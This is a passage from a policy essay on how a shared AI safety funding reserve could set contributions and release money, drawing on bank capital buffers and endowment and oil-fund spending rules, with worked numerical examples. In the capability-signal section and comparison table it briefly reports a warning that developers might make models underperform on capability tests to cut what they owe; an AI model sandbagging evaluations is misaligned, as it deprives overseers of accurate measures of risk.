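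The answer may change as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Compute would then supply some of the labour, so a fund that now struggles to hire enough people might be short of chips instead. Members holding cash could start buying more compute, but many others would probably be buying it too.

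## What signal should decide when members pay in more?

Members who want to save in good times have to agree on how to recognise them. Banking regulators faced the same problem after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and responded with the counter-cyclical capital buffer, part of the international banking rules called Basel III. The buffer is the closest existing model for a signal that raises contributions to a reserve.

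A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders stand to lose, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that regulators can require while lending is growing unusually fast. It can be up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with riskier ones counted more heavily. When banks take losses, regulators drop the requirement so that they can keep lending. Each bank holds its own buffer, so a shared safety reserve could copy the signal but not the way the buffer is held.

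### From lending to a buffer

Regulators start with everything that households and non-financial companies owe, as a percentage of the country's yearly output. They then compare this ratio with its trend:

credit-to-GDP gap = credit-to-GDP ratio − long-term trend of that ratio

If debts equal 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the suggested buffer is zero at a gap of 2 points or less and 2.5% at 10 points or more. It follows a straight line in between, for which the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the equation:

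suggested buffer (%) = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%.

The committee chose the gap after researchers compared several measures over past crises. Share and house prices fell back towards their trends well before banks got into trouble, so regulators who relied on them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits gave a clear warning before only some crises. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, worked well before 2007, but American regulators following them would have built a larger buffer before the 2001 recession than before the financial crisis.

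The rule counts credit from every kind of lender, so banks can't hide a boom by moving loans to other companies. It also applies to all banks lending in a country, including those that did nothing to cause the boom. A safety reserve could likewise measure its signal across the whole industry, which would make it harder for one member to lower its own rate.

Regulators review the buffer at least every quarter. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead, to give banks time to raise the capital, but cuts take effect at once. A year's notice would be too long for an AI reserve. If compute spending quadrupled in that year, members would owe the higher rate on four times the spending, and the boom might already be over.

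### Faults in the banking signal

The trend is a statistical estimate that is unreliable at turning points. Regulators calculate it from the data available at the time, so recalculating it years later can change both the trend and the gap for the same quarter. Statistical agencies also revise the underlying figures. Because the gap is based on a ratio, a fall in GDP can widen it, which would suggest more capital during a recession. Germany's version deals with this by keeping the previous quarter's figure whenever output is lower than a year earlier.

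Credit is also slow to fall when trouble starts. For these reasons the formula is only a starting point. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), requires regulators to use their judgement and explain which information they relied on. A safety reserve would probably need some judgement too, though its board would be judging the companies that pay for it.

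*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit but defends it as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, argues from European data that the gap is not always the best guide for covering banks' loan losses. Both could be right, because a signal can warn of trouble and still produce a buffer of the wrong size. The Bank of England later estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending, but the formula's maximum is 2.5%.

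### The 2020 releases and the move to a standing buffer

The Bank of England released its counter-cyclical buffer when the Covid-19 pandemic began, as it had after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union. It could not have foreseen either event, and neither followed from a lending boom. The Dutch central bank also reduced capital buffers in March 2020.

It is hard to tell how much these releases helped keep banks lending in 2020, because governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were providing cheap funding. The Dutch central bank took the effectiveness of its own reductions into account when it later set a standing buffer of 2%, which suggests that it found them useful. But this is the bank's judgment of its own decision, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison of similar banks with and without a release.

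Regulators' main lesson from these shocks was to keep a buffer in place before any boom appears. By November 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted or were adopting a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks hold when risks are neither low nor high. The targets range from 0.5% to 2%, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). Regulators wanted more capital they could release in a crisis, and they doubted they would always spot growing risks in time. Some also thought banks would be more willing to use capital that a regulator had explicitly released than to dip below a requirement still in force.

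The FTX Future Fund's collapse in November 2022 was a similar shock for AI safety, since it had nothing to do with AI revenue. A reserve whose members paid in only during booms might have had nothing saved by then.

### The same formula with compute spending

Members could replace the credit gap with the percentage by which their combined compute spending exceeds its trend. Suppose they pay 1% of that spending when it is up to 10% above trend and 4% when it is at least 50% above. Between those points the rate follows a straight line:

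contribution rate (%) = 1 + 0.075 × (gap − 10)

Members pay 2.5% at 30% above trend. The 1% minimum works like the standing buffer in banking because it brings in some money every year.

The trend is much harder to estimate for AI than for a country's debts, because AI spending multiplies every year. If members spent $10 billion last year and $39 billion this year, their contribution would depend almost entirely on how much growth they had agreed to treat as normal.

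| Growth treated as normal | Trend for this year | Actual spending | Rate | Paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | $25 billion | 56% above trend | 4% | $1.56 billion |
| 3 times a year | $30 billion | 30% above trend | 2.5% | $975 million |
| 4 times a year | $40 billion | 2.5% below trend | 1% | $390 million |

Members could defend any of these growth rates with real data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

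The error from a wrong trend also grows each year. If members expect spending to triple each year and it quadruples, spending will be 33% above trend after one year and 78% above after two. The rate then stays at its maximum even though growth never changed. If they expect spending to quadruple and it triples, they pay the minimum indefinitely.

They could update the trend every year, but then each boom would raise the trend used to measure the next. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. Suppose a reserve had applied the same formula to this revenue, using the previous year's growth as the trend. At the start of 2026, revenue would have been 49% above trend and the rate 3.9%. By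 August, revenue would have been only about 34% above the new, steeper trend, and the rate would have dropped to 2.8% even though growth had accelerated from 4.7 times a year to 7.5.

Members would have had the opposite argument over Anthropic's next results. Its revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Growth the quarter before was about 144%. Revenue was 40% below where that earlier rate would have put it, which looks like a slump, but growing 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by about 4.6 in a year, close to the two companies' combined growth in 2025. Understanding AI calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances, and members would have had to set a rate without knowing it.

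Bank regulators avoid some of this difficulty by dividing credit by GDP. The obvious equivalent for AI is compute spending divided by revenue, but members using that ratio would have cut their contributions during the boom. At Anthropic, it fell from about 200% in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026 because revenue grew faster than spending.

### Comparing six signals

The table compares compute spending with five other possible signals, based on how developers and data providers publish the figures now.

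| Signal | Availability | Delay | How members could distort it | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Published accounts at listed companies, estimates elsewhere | About a month after the quarter | Contract terms and accounting choices | Money |
| Funds raised | Filings and announcements | Days to months | Having cloud companies borrow instead | Money, and investors' hopes |
| Compute spending | Accounts and estimates | About a month, but part of it reflects older contracts | Moving costs between divisions | Money, and past plans |
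| Chip rental prices | Commercial indexes | Hours to a month | Large contracts can move prices | Competition for chips |
| Time between releases | Public announcements | Almost none | Delaying, splitting or renaming models | Competition between developers |
| Measured capability | Independent tests | Weeks, or longer for unreleased models | Making models do badly on tests | Risk |

#### Revenue, profit and fundraising

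Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue about a month after the quarter ended. Companies preparing to list in America normally provide audited accounts for full years and unaudited ones for recent quarters, so Anthropic's 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited. Unlisted companies may publish nothing comparable. Members could fill this gap by reporting their revenue to an accountant who publishes only the total.

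They would need to say which kind of revenue they meant. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, but its annualized revenue at the end of that year was about $9 billion. An annualized figure scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. It reflects a boom sooner, but one unusually good month can distort it, and auditors do not normally check it.

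A contract change can also move revenue even if AI use stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its products hosted by Microsoft and has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. If a reserve used revenue as its signal, members would need to adjust earlier years' revenue figures for changes like this.

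Profit would be a much worse choice. Anthropic lost about $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because the accounting value of convertible notes and derivatives changed. Its operating result excludes those changes but still swung from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the return to a loss alongside revenue of about $17 billion. If payments were based on profit, a member with these results would have paid less in a quarter when its sales grew by almost half.

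Funds raised can show investors' enthusiasm before customers have paid anything, but the amounts are irregular, since a company may raise billions in one quarter and nothing in the next three. A count of members' own fundraising would also miss much of the borrowing. Cloud companies use long contracts with AI developers to borrow money for data centres, and larger technology companies sometimes guarantee those contracts. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $700 billion for the year, but some of that serves their own products and customers unconnected to the reserve.

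#### Compute spending

Some compute spending comes from contracts signed long before, so a contribution rate tied to it could stay high after a slump had begun. New commitments might give an earlier signal. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, under agreements that run until 2045. That equals more than 22 years of spending at its third-quarter rate of about $10 billion a quarter. Members would have to decide how to count commitments that extend so far ahead.

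Spending also depends on both the amount of compute a company buys and its price. In the third quarter, Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term deals that cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). A company's spending can therefore rise because it is paying more for each chip, at a time when it may have less to spare for a safety reserve.

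Outsiders can only guess how much compute a developer uses when it is part of a larger company. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google does not publish how it divides chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. That uncertainty is far larger than the difference between 10% and 50% above trend, which would quadruple the contribution rate. Google could also lower DeepMind's apparent spending by assigning shared chips to another division, so auditors would have to check the allocation.

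With an industry-wide signal, one member's spending can also raise what the others owe. In the example with a $30 billion trend, suppose a member responsible for a quarter of the $39 billion spends another $1 billion. The rate rises from 2.5% to 2.75% for everyone, and the other members together owe an extra $73 million.

#### Chip rental prices

Rental prices show how hard companies are competing for chips, but they have not followed AI revenue closely. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that the hourly price of an H100 fell 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. Rental prices fell during the boom because more than 300 providers had entered the market.

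Prices then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By then, renters could hardly find any spare chips. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers every month. It also arranges some rentals, which gives it good information but a possible interest in the market.

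Most companies rent chips through private contracts of six months or more. Providers change their published on-demand prices only occasionally, so these prices can stay flat for long periods even as customers rent all the available chips. The share of chips in use would be a better signal for the on-demand market, but providers don't have to publish it.

Members would have to choose one price index and keep to it, because different indexes cover different rentals. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour by one measure of completed rentals, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Members would also have to choose a chip. By late October, rents had risen 35% since January for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, Asianet Newsable reported. If the January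 price were the trend, the H100 would give a contribution rate of about 2.9%, and either of the newer chips would give the maximum of 4%.

A high rental price is also an odd reason to collect more money, because each dollar will buy fewer chip-hours. The price would be more useful for deciding when the reserve should use its options or interrupt members' work.

#### Releases and capability

The time between model releases is the most direct public sign of competition. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Two months later, Epoch was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But if members paid more when releases came close together, each would have a reason to call a new model an update. If a developer held back a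 model because it was dangerous, the longer gap would also look like weaker competition and lower everyone's contributions.

Capability is closer to the reserve's purpose, because more capable models can generally do more harm. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, so members would first have to decide which abilities worry them. In November, Epoch also changed how it calculates the index, so members would need to agree on a version in advance. Otherwise, a change of method could alter what they owe.

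The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting compulsory compute shares according to measured capability, but warns that companies might make their models underperform on the tests. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. And a company can build a more capable model while short of money, so a capability signal could raise its contributions when it is least able to make them.

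### A cautious first rule

Even at a flat rate, a member's payment grows with its contribution base. If compute spending quadruples, payments at 2.5% quadruple too. If the rate instead rises from 1% to 4% as spending quadruples, payments grow sixteenfold. Epoch's series for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue covers less than three years, so members have little basis for choosing a trend that could affect payments this much.

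The reserve could start with a narrow range of contribution rates, such as 2% to 3%. In the example where members spend $39 billion, a badly chosen trend would then move contributions only between $780 million and $1.17 billion, instead of between $390 million and $1.56 billion. The reserve would save less in a boom, but members would be less likely to leave over a rate they thought was a statistical mistake.

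Revenue seems the best signal for adjusting the rate within that range. It is available sooner than most estimates of compute, and auditors check it once a year. It also shows more directly than the other signals whether members can pay. Compute spending could still serve as the contribution base. Revenue does not measure danger, so the board could be allowed to raise the rate by half a percentage point when capability jumps or a serious accident occurs, provided it publishes its reasons. Bank regulators have a similar duty to explain their decisions.

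## Which release rule works best across a boom and a slump?

Once members have paid into the reserve, they need a rule for when to release the money. The best rule depends on when safety research is most valuable, and people who have thought about this disagree.

### Spend in the slump or in the boom?

The main reasons to release reserves in a slump are that chips may be cheap and that research groups lose staff when developers and donors cut their budgets. A group that breaks up is hard to rebuild because organisations need years to develop and earn trust, as *We need unhobbled donors* points out. In the French study of company R&D, the firms with the tightest credit cut research sharply in recessions and did not make up the lost work afterwards. A payment that keeps a group together through two bad years may achieve more than a larger one after its members have left.

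The case for releasing reserves during a boom is that capabilities and risks may rise fastest then. A finding that arrives two years later can't change how developers built the models they have already released.

The AI Futures Project objects that a constant share of compute provides most of its extra time while models are still weak. This is an argument for saving until models are more capable, but that may not happen during a boom and could happen in a slump instead.

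Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a stronger case for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a donor who had invested well could plausibly have 10 to 100 times as much by then, and could buy research labour from AI systems instead of struggling to hire people. They also discuss the risks of waiting, such as that new money might crowd out the donor's or that the donor's values might change.

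Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that a large donor should spend 30% to 50% of its current budget before the end of 2029, compared with about 5% in a draft of MacAskill's argument. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth would grow as fast as the money a donor saved. In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion now and supply half of a year's funding. If the donor waited for a tenfold gain, the $10 billion would supply only 1% of a year's funding, which by then would total $1 trillion. Manifund also thinks that organisations need time to grow and that donors learn by giving.

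Manifund's argument is the better one for a shared safety reserve. A reserve that holds mostly cash is very unlikely to grow tenfold, so a long wait could be justified only if research will be more valuable later.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model one funder who decides how much to spend each year before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives on an unknown date. In most of their scenarios, the funder does best by spending between 5% and 35% of its capital a year, and the best rate is highest when AGI is probably close and hard to make safe.

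Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", in which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder spends 10% of its money in the six months after the alarm, the plan scores 36% higher than with no alarm. If it spends 20% over a year, the plan scores 56% higher. The alarm also makes it worth spending more beforehand. They chose the inputs themselves, and no real alarm would be so reliable, but the results support regular spending with some money held back for an emergency.

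The arguments for the slump and the boom can both be right, because one is mostly about price and the other about value. Leaving aside the benefit of keeping teams together, a dollar does more good in the boom if:

value of research in the boom ÷ value in the slump > price in the boom ÷ price in the slump

If a unit of compute costs $1.50 in the boom and $0.70 in the slump, the research it supports has to be worth more than 2.1 times as much in the boom to justify using the reserve then. No one appears to have measured these values, so members will need a rule that works reasonably well even if they disagree about them.

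### Yale's rule: change spending slowly

Universities have a similar problem with their endowments, the invested funds that pay for part of their work. Many spend a fixed percentage of the endowment's average value over several years. Yale uses a weighted average instead:

this year's spending = 80% × last year's spending, adjusted for inflation + 20% × 5.25% × the endowment's value two years earlier

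Firstlinks adds that spending must stay between 4.5% and 6% of that earlier value. *Yale endowment tops 7 bil after decade of strong growth* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1999) describes Yale's older rule, which gave only 70% of the weight to the previous year's spending and so responded faster to markets.

The upper limit matters most in a crash. Suppose an endowment of $1 billion pays out $52.5 million a year and then loses 29% of its value. Ignoring inflation, the weighted average eventually gives a payout of about $49.5 million, a cut of 6%. But the upper limit, 6% of the remaining $710 million, holds the payout to $42.6 million, a cut of 19%. The limit protects the fund by giving the university less when its other income may be falling too.

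Yale had a similar experience after the financial crisis. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Yale tightens its belt another notch* reports that the university's endowment fell 29% in the year to June 2009, from $22.9 billion to $16.3 billion. The payout fell 6.7% in the next academic year, and Yale expected a further 13% cut the year after, for a total of about 19%. The university laid off about a hundred staff, paused most construction and prepared to defer many faculty searches.

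Yale's administrators departed from the formula by holding back about $118 million to spread cuts over several years, because they expected spending to reach the 6% limit in 2011 and 2012, according to Yale Daily News. Yale had raised its spending quickly before the crash, from $616 million in fiscal 2006 to $850 million in fiscal 2008, according to Harvard Magazine's *Yale endowment losses and spending cuts deepen* (2009). *Endowment Spending* finds the same fault in moving averages, which may let institutions spend too much while markets rise strongly and then force cuts when markets fall sharply.

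Other universities cut payouts more than their own rules required. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, studied about 200 American universities that award doctorates, using data from 1987 to 2009. The universities generally followed their payout rules after good investment years, but many paid out less than the rules implied after bad ones. During the financial crisis, 27% of colleges and universities expected to reduce their endowment spending rates for the rest of fiscal 2009 (TIAA, 2017).

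The pattern in Brown and colleagues' study came entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10% of their value when the current president took office. This suggests that presidents did not want to leave behind a smaller endowment than they had inherited. An investment loss equal to 10% of a university's budget also reduced the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty by 2.9% that year and another 6.1% the next, but had no detectable effect on the number of administrators.

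The managers of a safety reserve might behave the same way, since no one wants to be remembered for emptying the fund. A release rule therefore needs to specify when managers are required to release reserves, as well as when they are allowed to.

Yale's rule would also respond too slowly for AI. Yale's endowment earned 40.2% in fiscal 2021, but spending was only 3.8% of the endowment the next year and didn't return to above 5% until fiscal 2025, according to Yale University's *Financial Report 2024–2025* (2025). The university considers this a success because the payout was still rising after four years in which the endowment had barely grown. But a safety team that waited four years for the benefits of a boom would miss several generations of models.

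### Norway's rule: a limit with room for emergencies

Norway puts its government's income from oil and gas into a national fund and uses a simple guideline for spending it:

average yearly spending from the fund = 3% × the fund's value

The 3% is the return the government expects after inflation, so spending that much should preserve the fund's value. Until the 2018 budget, the figure was 4%. The government can spend more in bad years if it spends less in good ones. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* estimates that spending 2.7% in normal times, plus extra in setbacks, will average 3%.

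The pandemic tested Norway's rule for spending from its oil fund. Before the pandemic, the government planned to spend 243.6 billion kroner in 2020, or 2.6% of the fund (*National Budget 2020*). By late May it had raised the plan to 424.6 billion kroner, or 4.2% (OGV Energy's *Norway raises spending from oil fund to 44 billion in 2020*). BNP Paribas later put the year's figure at 3.9%. In its *2021 national budget*, the government planned to return to 3%.

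The guideline let the government spend much more within months and then return to its limit, which is what matters for a reserve. The government did not have to show that the setback was related to oil. A safety reserve would need an equally broad provision to help researchers after a shock like the failure of FTX.

Norway had advantages that a shared reserve would lack. Its fund was worth almost five times the mainland economy's annual output in 2024, according to the IMF (2025), so a bad year made little difference to the fund. The government could also count on continued oil revenue, and the fund had no members who might leave.

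The percentage itself would be far too low. A reserve that spent 3% a year would need $20 billion to support the $600 million-a-year research programme described earlier. At Yale's 5.25%, it would still need more than $11 billion. Yale and Norway want their funds to last for generations, but a reserve that only has to last through a two-year slump needs far less. If contributions still covered half of the programme's yearly cost, a $600 million reserve could cover the other half for both years, though members would have to accept that it would be empty at the end.

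Norway's government worries about large swings in its fund, which pays for more than a quarter of its budget. In 2025 the fund fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April, before recovering. If the government spends 3% of the fund each year, a fall of that size means about 60 billion kroner less to spend annually. Its spending guideline therefore lets it adjust to large changes over several years.

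### Chile's rule: spend normal income

Chile depends heavily on copper, whose price rises and falls sharply. In 2001 its government began setting its spending according to what it would earn in a normal year:

permitted spending = revenue at trend GDP and long-term metal prices − target surplus

DIPRES, Chile's budget office, explains that the original target was a surplus of 1% of GDP. If GDP is $200 billion and normal revenue is $50 billion, the government may spend $48 billion. If high copper prices raise revenue to $60 billion, it saves $12 billion. If revenue falls to $42 billion, it still spends $48 billion and draws $6 billion from its savings.

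Chile saved heavily while copper was expensive, and by 2008 the government's net assets had passed 20% of GDP, according to *Chile's Fiscal Rule*. The government then spent heavily when the country went into recession in 2009. Frankel (2019), in *A solution to fiscal procyclicality*, attributes President Michelle Bachelet's low approval ratings in June 2008 partly to public resentment that her government would not spend the soaring copper receipts. Members of a safety reserve would probably face similar complaints from researchers during a boom.

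Chile followed its rule more closely in the boom than in the slump. In 2009 the government spent more than the rule allowed, without an agreed procedure for doing so. The rule began as a voluntary commitment, so the government was free to break it. Because the government had savings, the extra spending was probably sensible, but people argued afterward about what the rule had meant.

Part of that argument was about how to calculate normal revenue. *Structural fiscal balances* reports that an advisory committee questioned the government's decision to leave temporary tax cuts out of its estimate. Libertad y Desarrollo (2011), a Chilean policy institute, noted that the estimate of the long-term copper price had itself risen strongly, which made it hard for the rule to keep spending steady.

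A safety reserve could copy Chile's rule by paying out the contribution rate multiplied by members' normal compute spending. But Chile had decades of copper price data, while AI developers have only a few years of very fast growth. If members mistook a boom for normal growth, they would promise researchers money that would not arrive.

### Four rules on one path

To compare release rules suited to a safety reserve, suppose members' compute spending triples over three years, falls for two and then recovers. Members pay 2% of that spending into the reserve every year. The reserve starts empty, earns no interest and spends everything it releases on compute. One unit of compute is the amount that $1 billion buys in the first year.

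Members could choose one of four release rules:

- **Pay as received:** the fund pays out each year's contributions.
- **Half the fund:** it pays out half of what it holds after that year's contributions.
- **Save for the slump:** it pays $0.8 billion when members' compute spending rises and up to $2.4 billion when it falls. The first year counts as a rise.
- **Wait for the signal:** it pays $0.4 billion a year, but releases everything it holds when a measure of AI capability crosses an agreed level. That happens in the third year.

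All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the price is per unit of compute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' compute spending | 40 | 80 | 120 | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Paid in at 2% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Price of compute | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Payout: pay as received | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
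| Payout: half the fund | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Payout: save for the slump | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Payout: wait for the signal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The fund that saves for the slump runs out in the fifth year. It begins that year with $1.2 billion and receives another $1.0 billion, so it can pay only $2.2 billion of the $2.4 billion limit. If the slump lasted another year, the fund could pay out only that year's contributions.

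Dividing each payout by the price gives the compute that researchers receive.

| | Units in year 3 | Units in years 4 and 5 | Units over six years | Money left | Largest one-year cut in payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as received | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.3 | $0 | 50% |
| Half the fund | 1.1 | 3.4 | 7.2 | $1.5 billion | 16% |
| Save for the slump | 0.5 | 5.8 | 8.6 | $1.0 billion | 64% |
| Wait for the signal | 2.7 | 1.0 | 4.8 | $2.8 billion | 90% |

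Saving for the slump buys the most compute and still leaves $1 billion. But researchers get very little in the third year, when capabilities may be rising fastest. They also face a 64% cut in the sixth year, just as business recovers. A group that hired people during the slump would then have to lay off many of them, unless other funders had returned.

Paying out half the fund each year gives up some compute in return for steadier support. Each payout is half of this year's contributions, a quarter of last year's, an eighth of the previous year's, and so on. The fund therefore never runs out, and its payouts change only gradually through the boom and the slump. If members spent the leftover money at the sixth year's price, this rule would buy 8.8 units in total, more than the 8.3 from paying out money as it arrives.

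Waiting for the signal looks worst because it spends most of its money when compute is most expensive. Its supporters would reply that research in the third year is worth more. If we count leftover money as the compute it would buy at the sixth year's price, this rule beats the other three once a unit of compute in the third year is worth about 1.9 times a unit in any other year. The AI Futures Project might well accept such a ratio for a year when AI systems become very capable.

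But researchers would have to use eight times as much compute in the third year as in the second. Manifund doubts that donors can move quickly from small sums to huge ones, and a fund that had given groups little for two years would have done nothing to prepare them. The signal could also be wrong. If it fired falsely, the fund would have nothing saved when the slump began. If it never fired, researchers would receive $2.4 billion over the six years while $6.4 billion sat unspent.

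### What the example cannot prove

The ranking by total compute comes entirely from the invented prices. If compute cost $1 billion a unit every year, all four rules would buy the same 8.8 units once members had spent the leftover money. Swapping the prices in the second and third years with those in the fourth and fifth would make compute cheap in the boom and expensive in the slump. Waiting for the signal would then buy 10.4 units, and saving for the slump would buy 8.1, again counting leftover money. Such prices are plausible, since the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell during the boom of 2024 and 2025.

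The example also assumes that members recognise the slump as soon as it starts, but compute bills can lag behind revenue. If members recognised it a year late, the fund that saves for the slump would pay out only $0.8 billion in the fourth year. It would still hold $1.4 billion at the end of the fifth, having missed the chance to buy much of the cheap compute.

Chile's rule is hard to add to the comparison because no one would know what level of spending was normal. Over the six years, members spend an average of about $73 billion a year, which would justify a steady payout of almost $1.5 billion a year. But in the third year, after spending had risen from $40 billion to $80 billion to $120 billion, they might reasonably have taken $120 billion as normal and promised $2.4 billion a year.

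The example also leaves out the value of keeping a team together and of the staff and model access that researchers need. A different slump could change the results. One invented path can show how the rules work and what they trade off, but it can't establish which rule is best.

### Should a committee decide?

Members could let a committee decide on releases. The committee could, for example, notice a false signal or help researchers after a shock that the rule doesn't cover.

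But developers would have strong reasons to put pressure on it. The AI Futures Project discusses this problem when it compares fixed compute shares with a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk. It thinks good assessors could do better than a fixed share because they could respond to actual dangers. But companies would press the assessors to call their AI safe, and a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a developer it disliked. A breach of a compute share is also much easier to see than a biased judgement, which may be impossible to prove.

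A committee can also do harm by delaying. The AI Safety Fund took about a year to answer its applicants, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had to compete for compute in each quarterly budget. In a slump, a committee that can't agree may keep the money, as many universities did after bad investment years. David Swensen, who managed Yale's endowment, defended its spending rule during the crisis, telling the Yale Daily News that without one "there's just no sense of budget discipline at all."

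A committee may not be better at judging when capabilities have become dangerous, either. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. If a committee had to be unanimous before releasing money, one developer could prolong this delay by disputing the evidence.

### A rule that a committee can override in public

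Members could let the fund follow a formula unless a committee publicly overrides it. Bank regulators do something similar when they depart from the formula for the counter-cyclical buffer and explain why.

Chile offers a more detailed model. After the trouble of 2009, the Comité Asesor's *Propuestas para perfeccionar la regla fiscal* (2011) reviewed the country's fiscal rule and considered escape clauses. According to Libertad y Desarrollo, the advisory committee recommended letting only the executive invoke a clause, for an event such as a war, a natural disaster or a severe shock from abroad. An independent fiscal council would then report to Congress on whether the use was valid, and the government would need a plan for returning to its target. Three years later, the IMF was still advising Chile to adopt an explicit clause for "large, clearly defined shocks" (quoted in BBVA's *Institucionalidad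 Fiscal*, 2015).

A safety reserve's committee could be allowed to release extra money at once. It would publish the amount, its reasons and a plan for rebuilding the fund. An independent reviewer would then report on whether the release met the agreed conditions. If the reviewer had to approve it first, researchers might wait too long.

The committee should have much less freedom to pay out below the formula. In Brown and colleagues' study, universities departed from their rules mainly by holding money back when it was needed. A member that wanted to save cash could find many respectable reasons for the reserve to save cash too. The committee might still need to stop a payment because of fraud or a lack of good projects, but it should have to explain that publicly as well.

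An override shortly before a slump can leave researchers with less compute overall. Suppose the fund that pays out half its balance releases $2.5 billion in the third year instead of $1.7 billion, after a jump in capabilities. Researchers get about 1.7 units of compute that year instead of 1.1. In the next two years, the fund pays about $1.05 billion and $1.03 billion, instead of $1.45 billion and $1.23 billion. Researchers lose about 0.7 units over those two years, more than they gained in the third, because compute is cheaper in the slump.

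The payout would also fall by 58% in the fourth year, so the committee would do better to spend the extra money on experiments that need a lot of compute for a short time than on permanent staff.

Overrides could become routine, but they don't have to. American colleges and universities withdrew $33.4 billion from their endowments in fiscal 2025, and only 5.3% of that was special spending above their normal policies, according to NACUBO-Commonfund. But that was a good year for many investors, so it is weak evidence of how colleges would act in a crisis. Norway is better evidence that a fund can make a big exception without giving up its rule, because it planned to return to 3% the year after its large pandemic withdrawal.

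Paying out half the fund each year, with a public override, seems the best starting point for members who disagree about when research is worth most. Researchers keep receiving money even if nobody identifies a slump in time, and the committee can use the override to spend more when capabilities jump. Members who are confident that chips will be cheap in a slump could save more aggressively, but they should then reduce payouts gradually when business recovers, to limit swings in funding. *Chile's Structural Fiscal Surplus Rule* finds a similar trade-off in a model of Chile's economy, where a more strongly counter-cyclical rule can steady the economy but makes government spending or taxes swing much more.

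## How would a reserve change what developers do?

The comparison of release rules assumed that members pay what they owe and otherwise carry on as before. A real developer could let the others pay, or pay and then cut its own safety work. The reserve might also change how fast members build new AI models, though some economists' models predict a speedup and others a slowdown.

### Why each developer would rather the others paid

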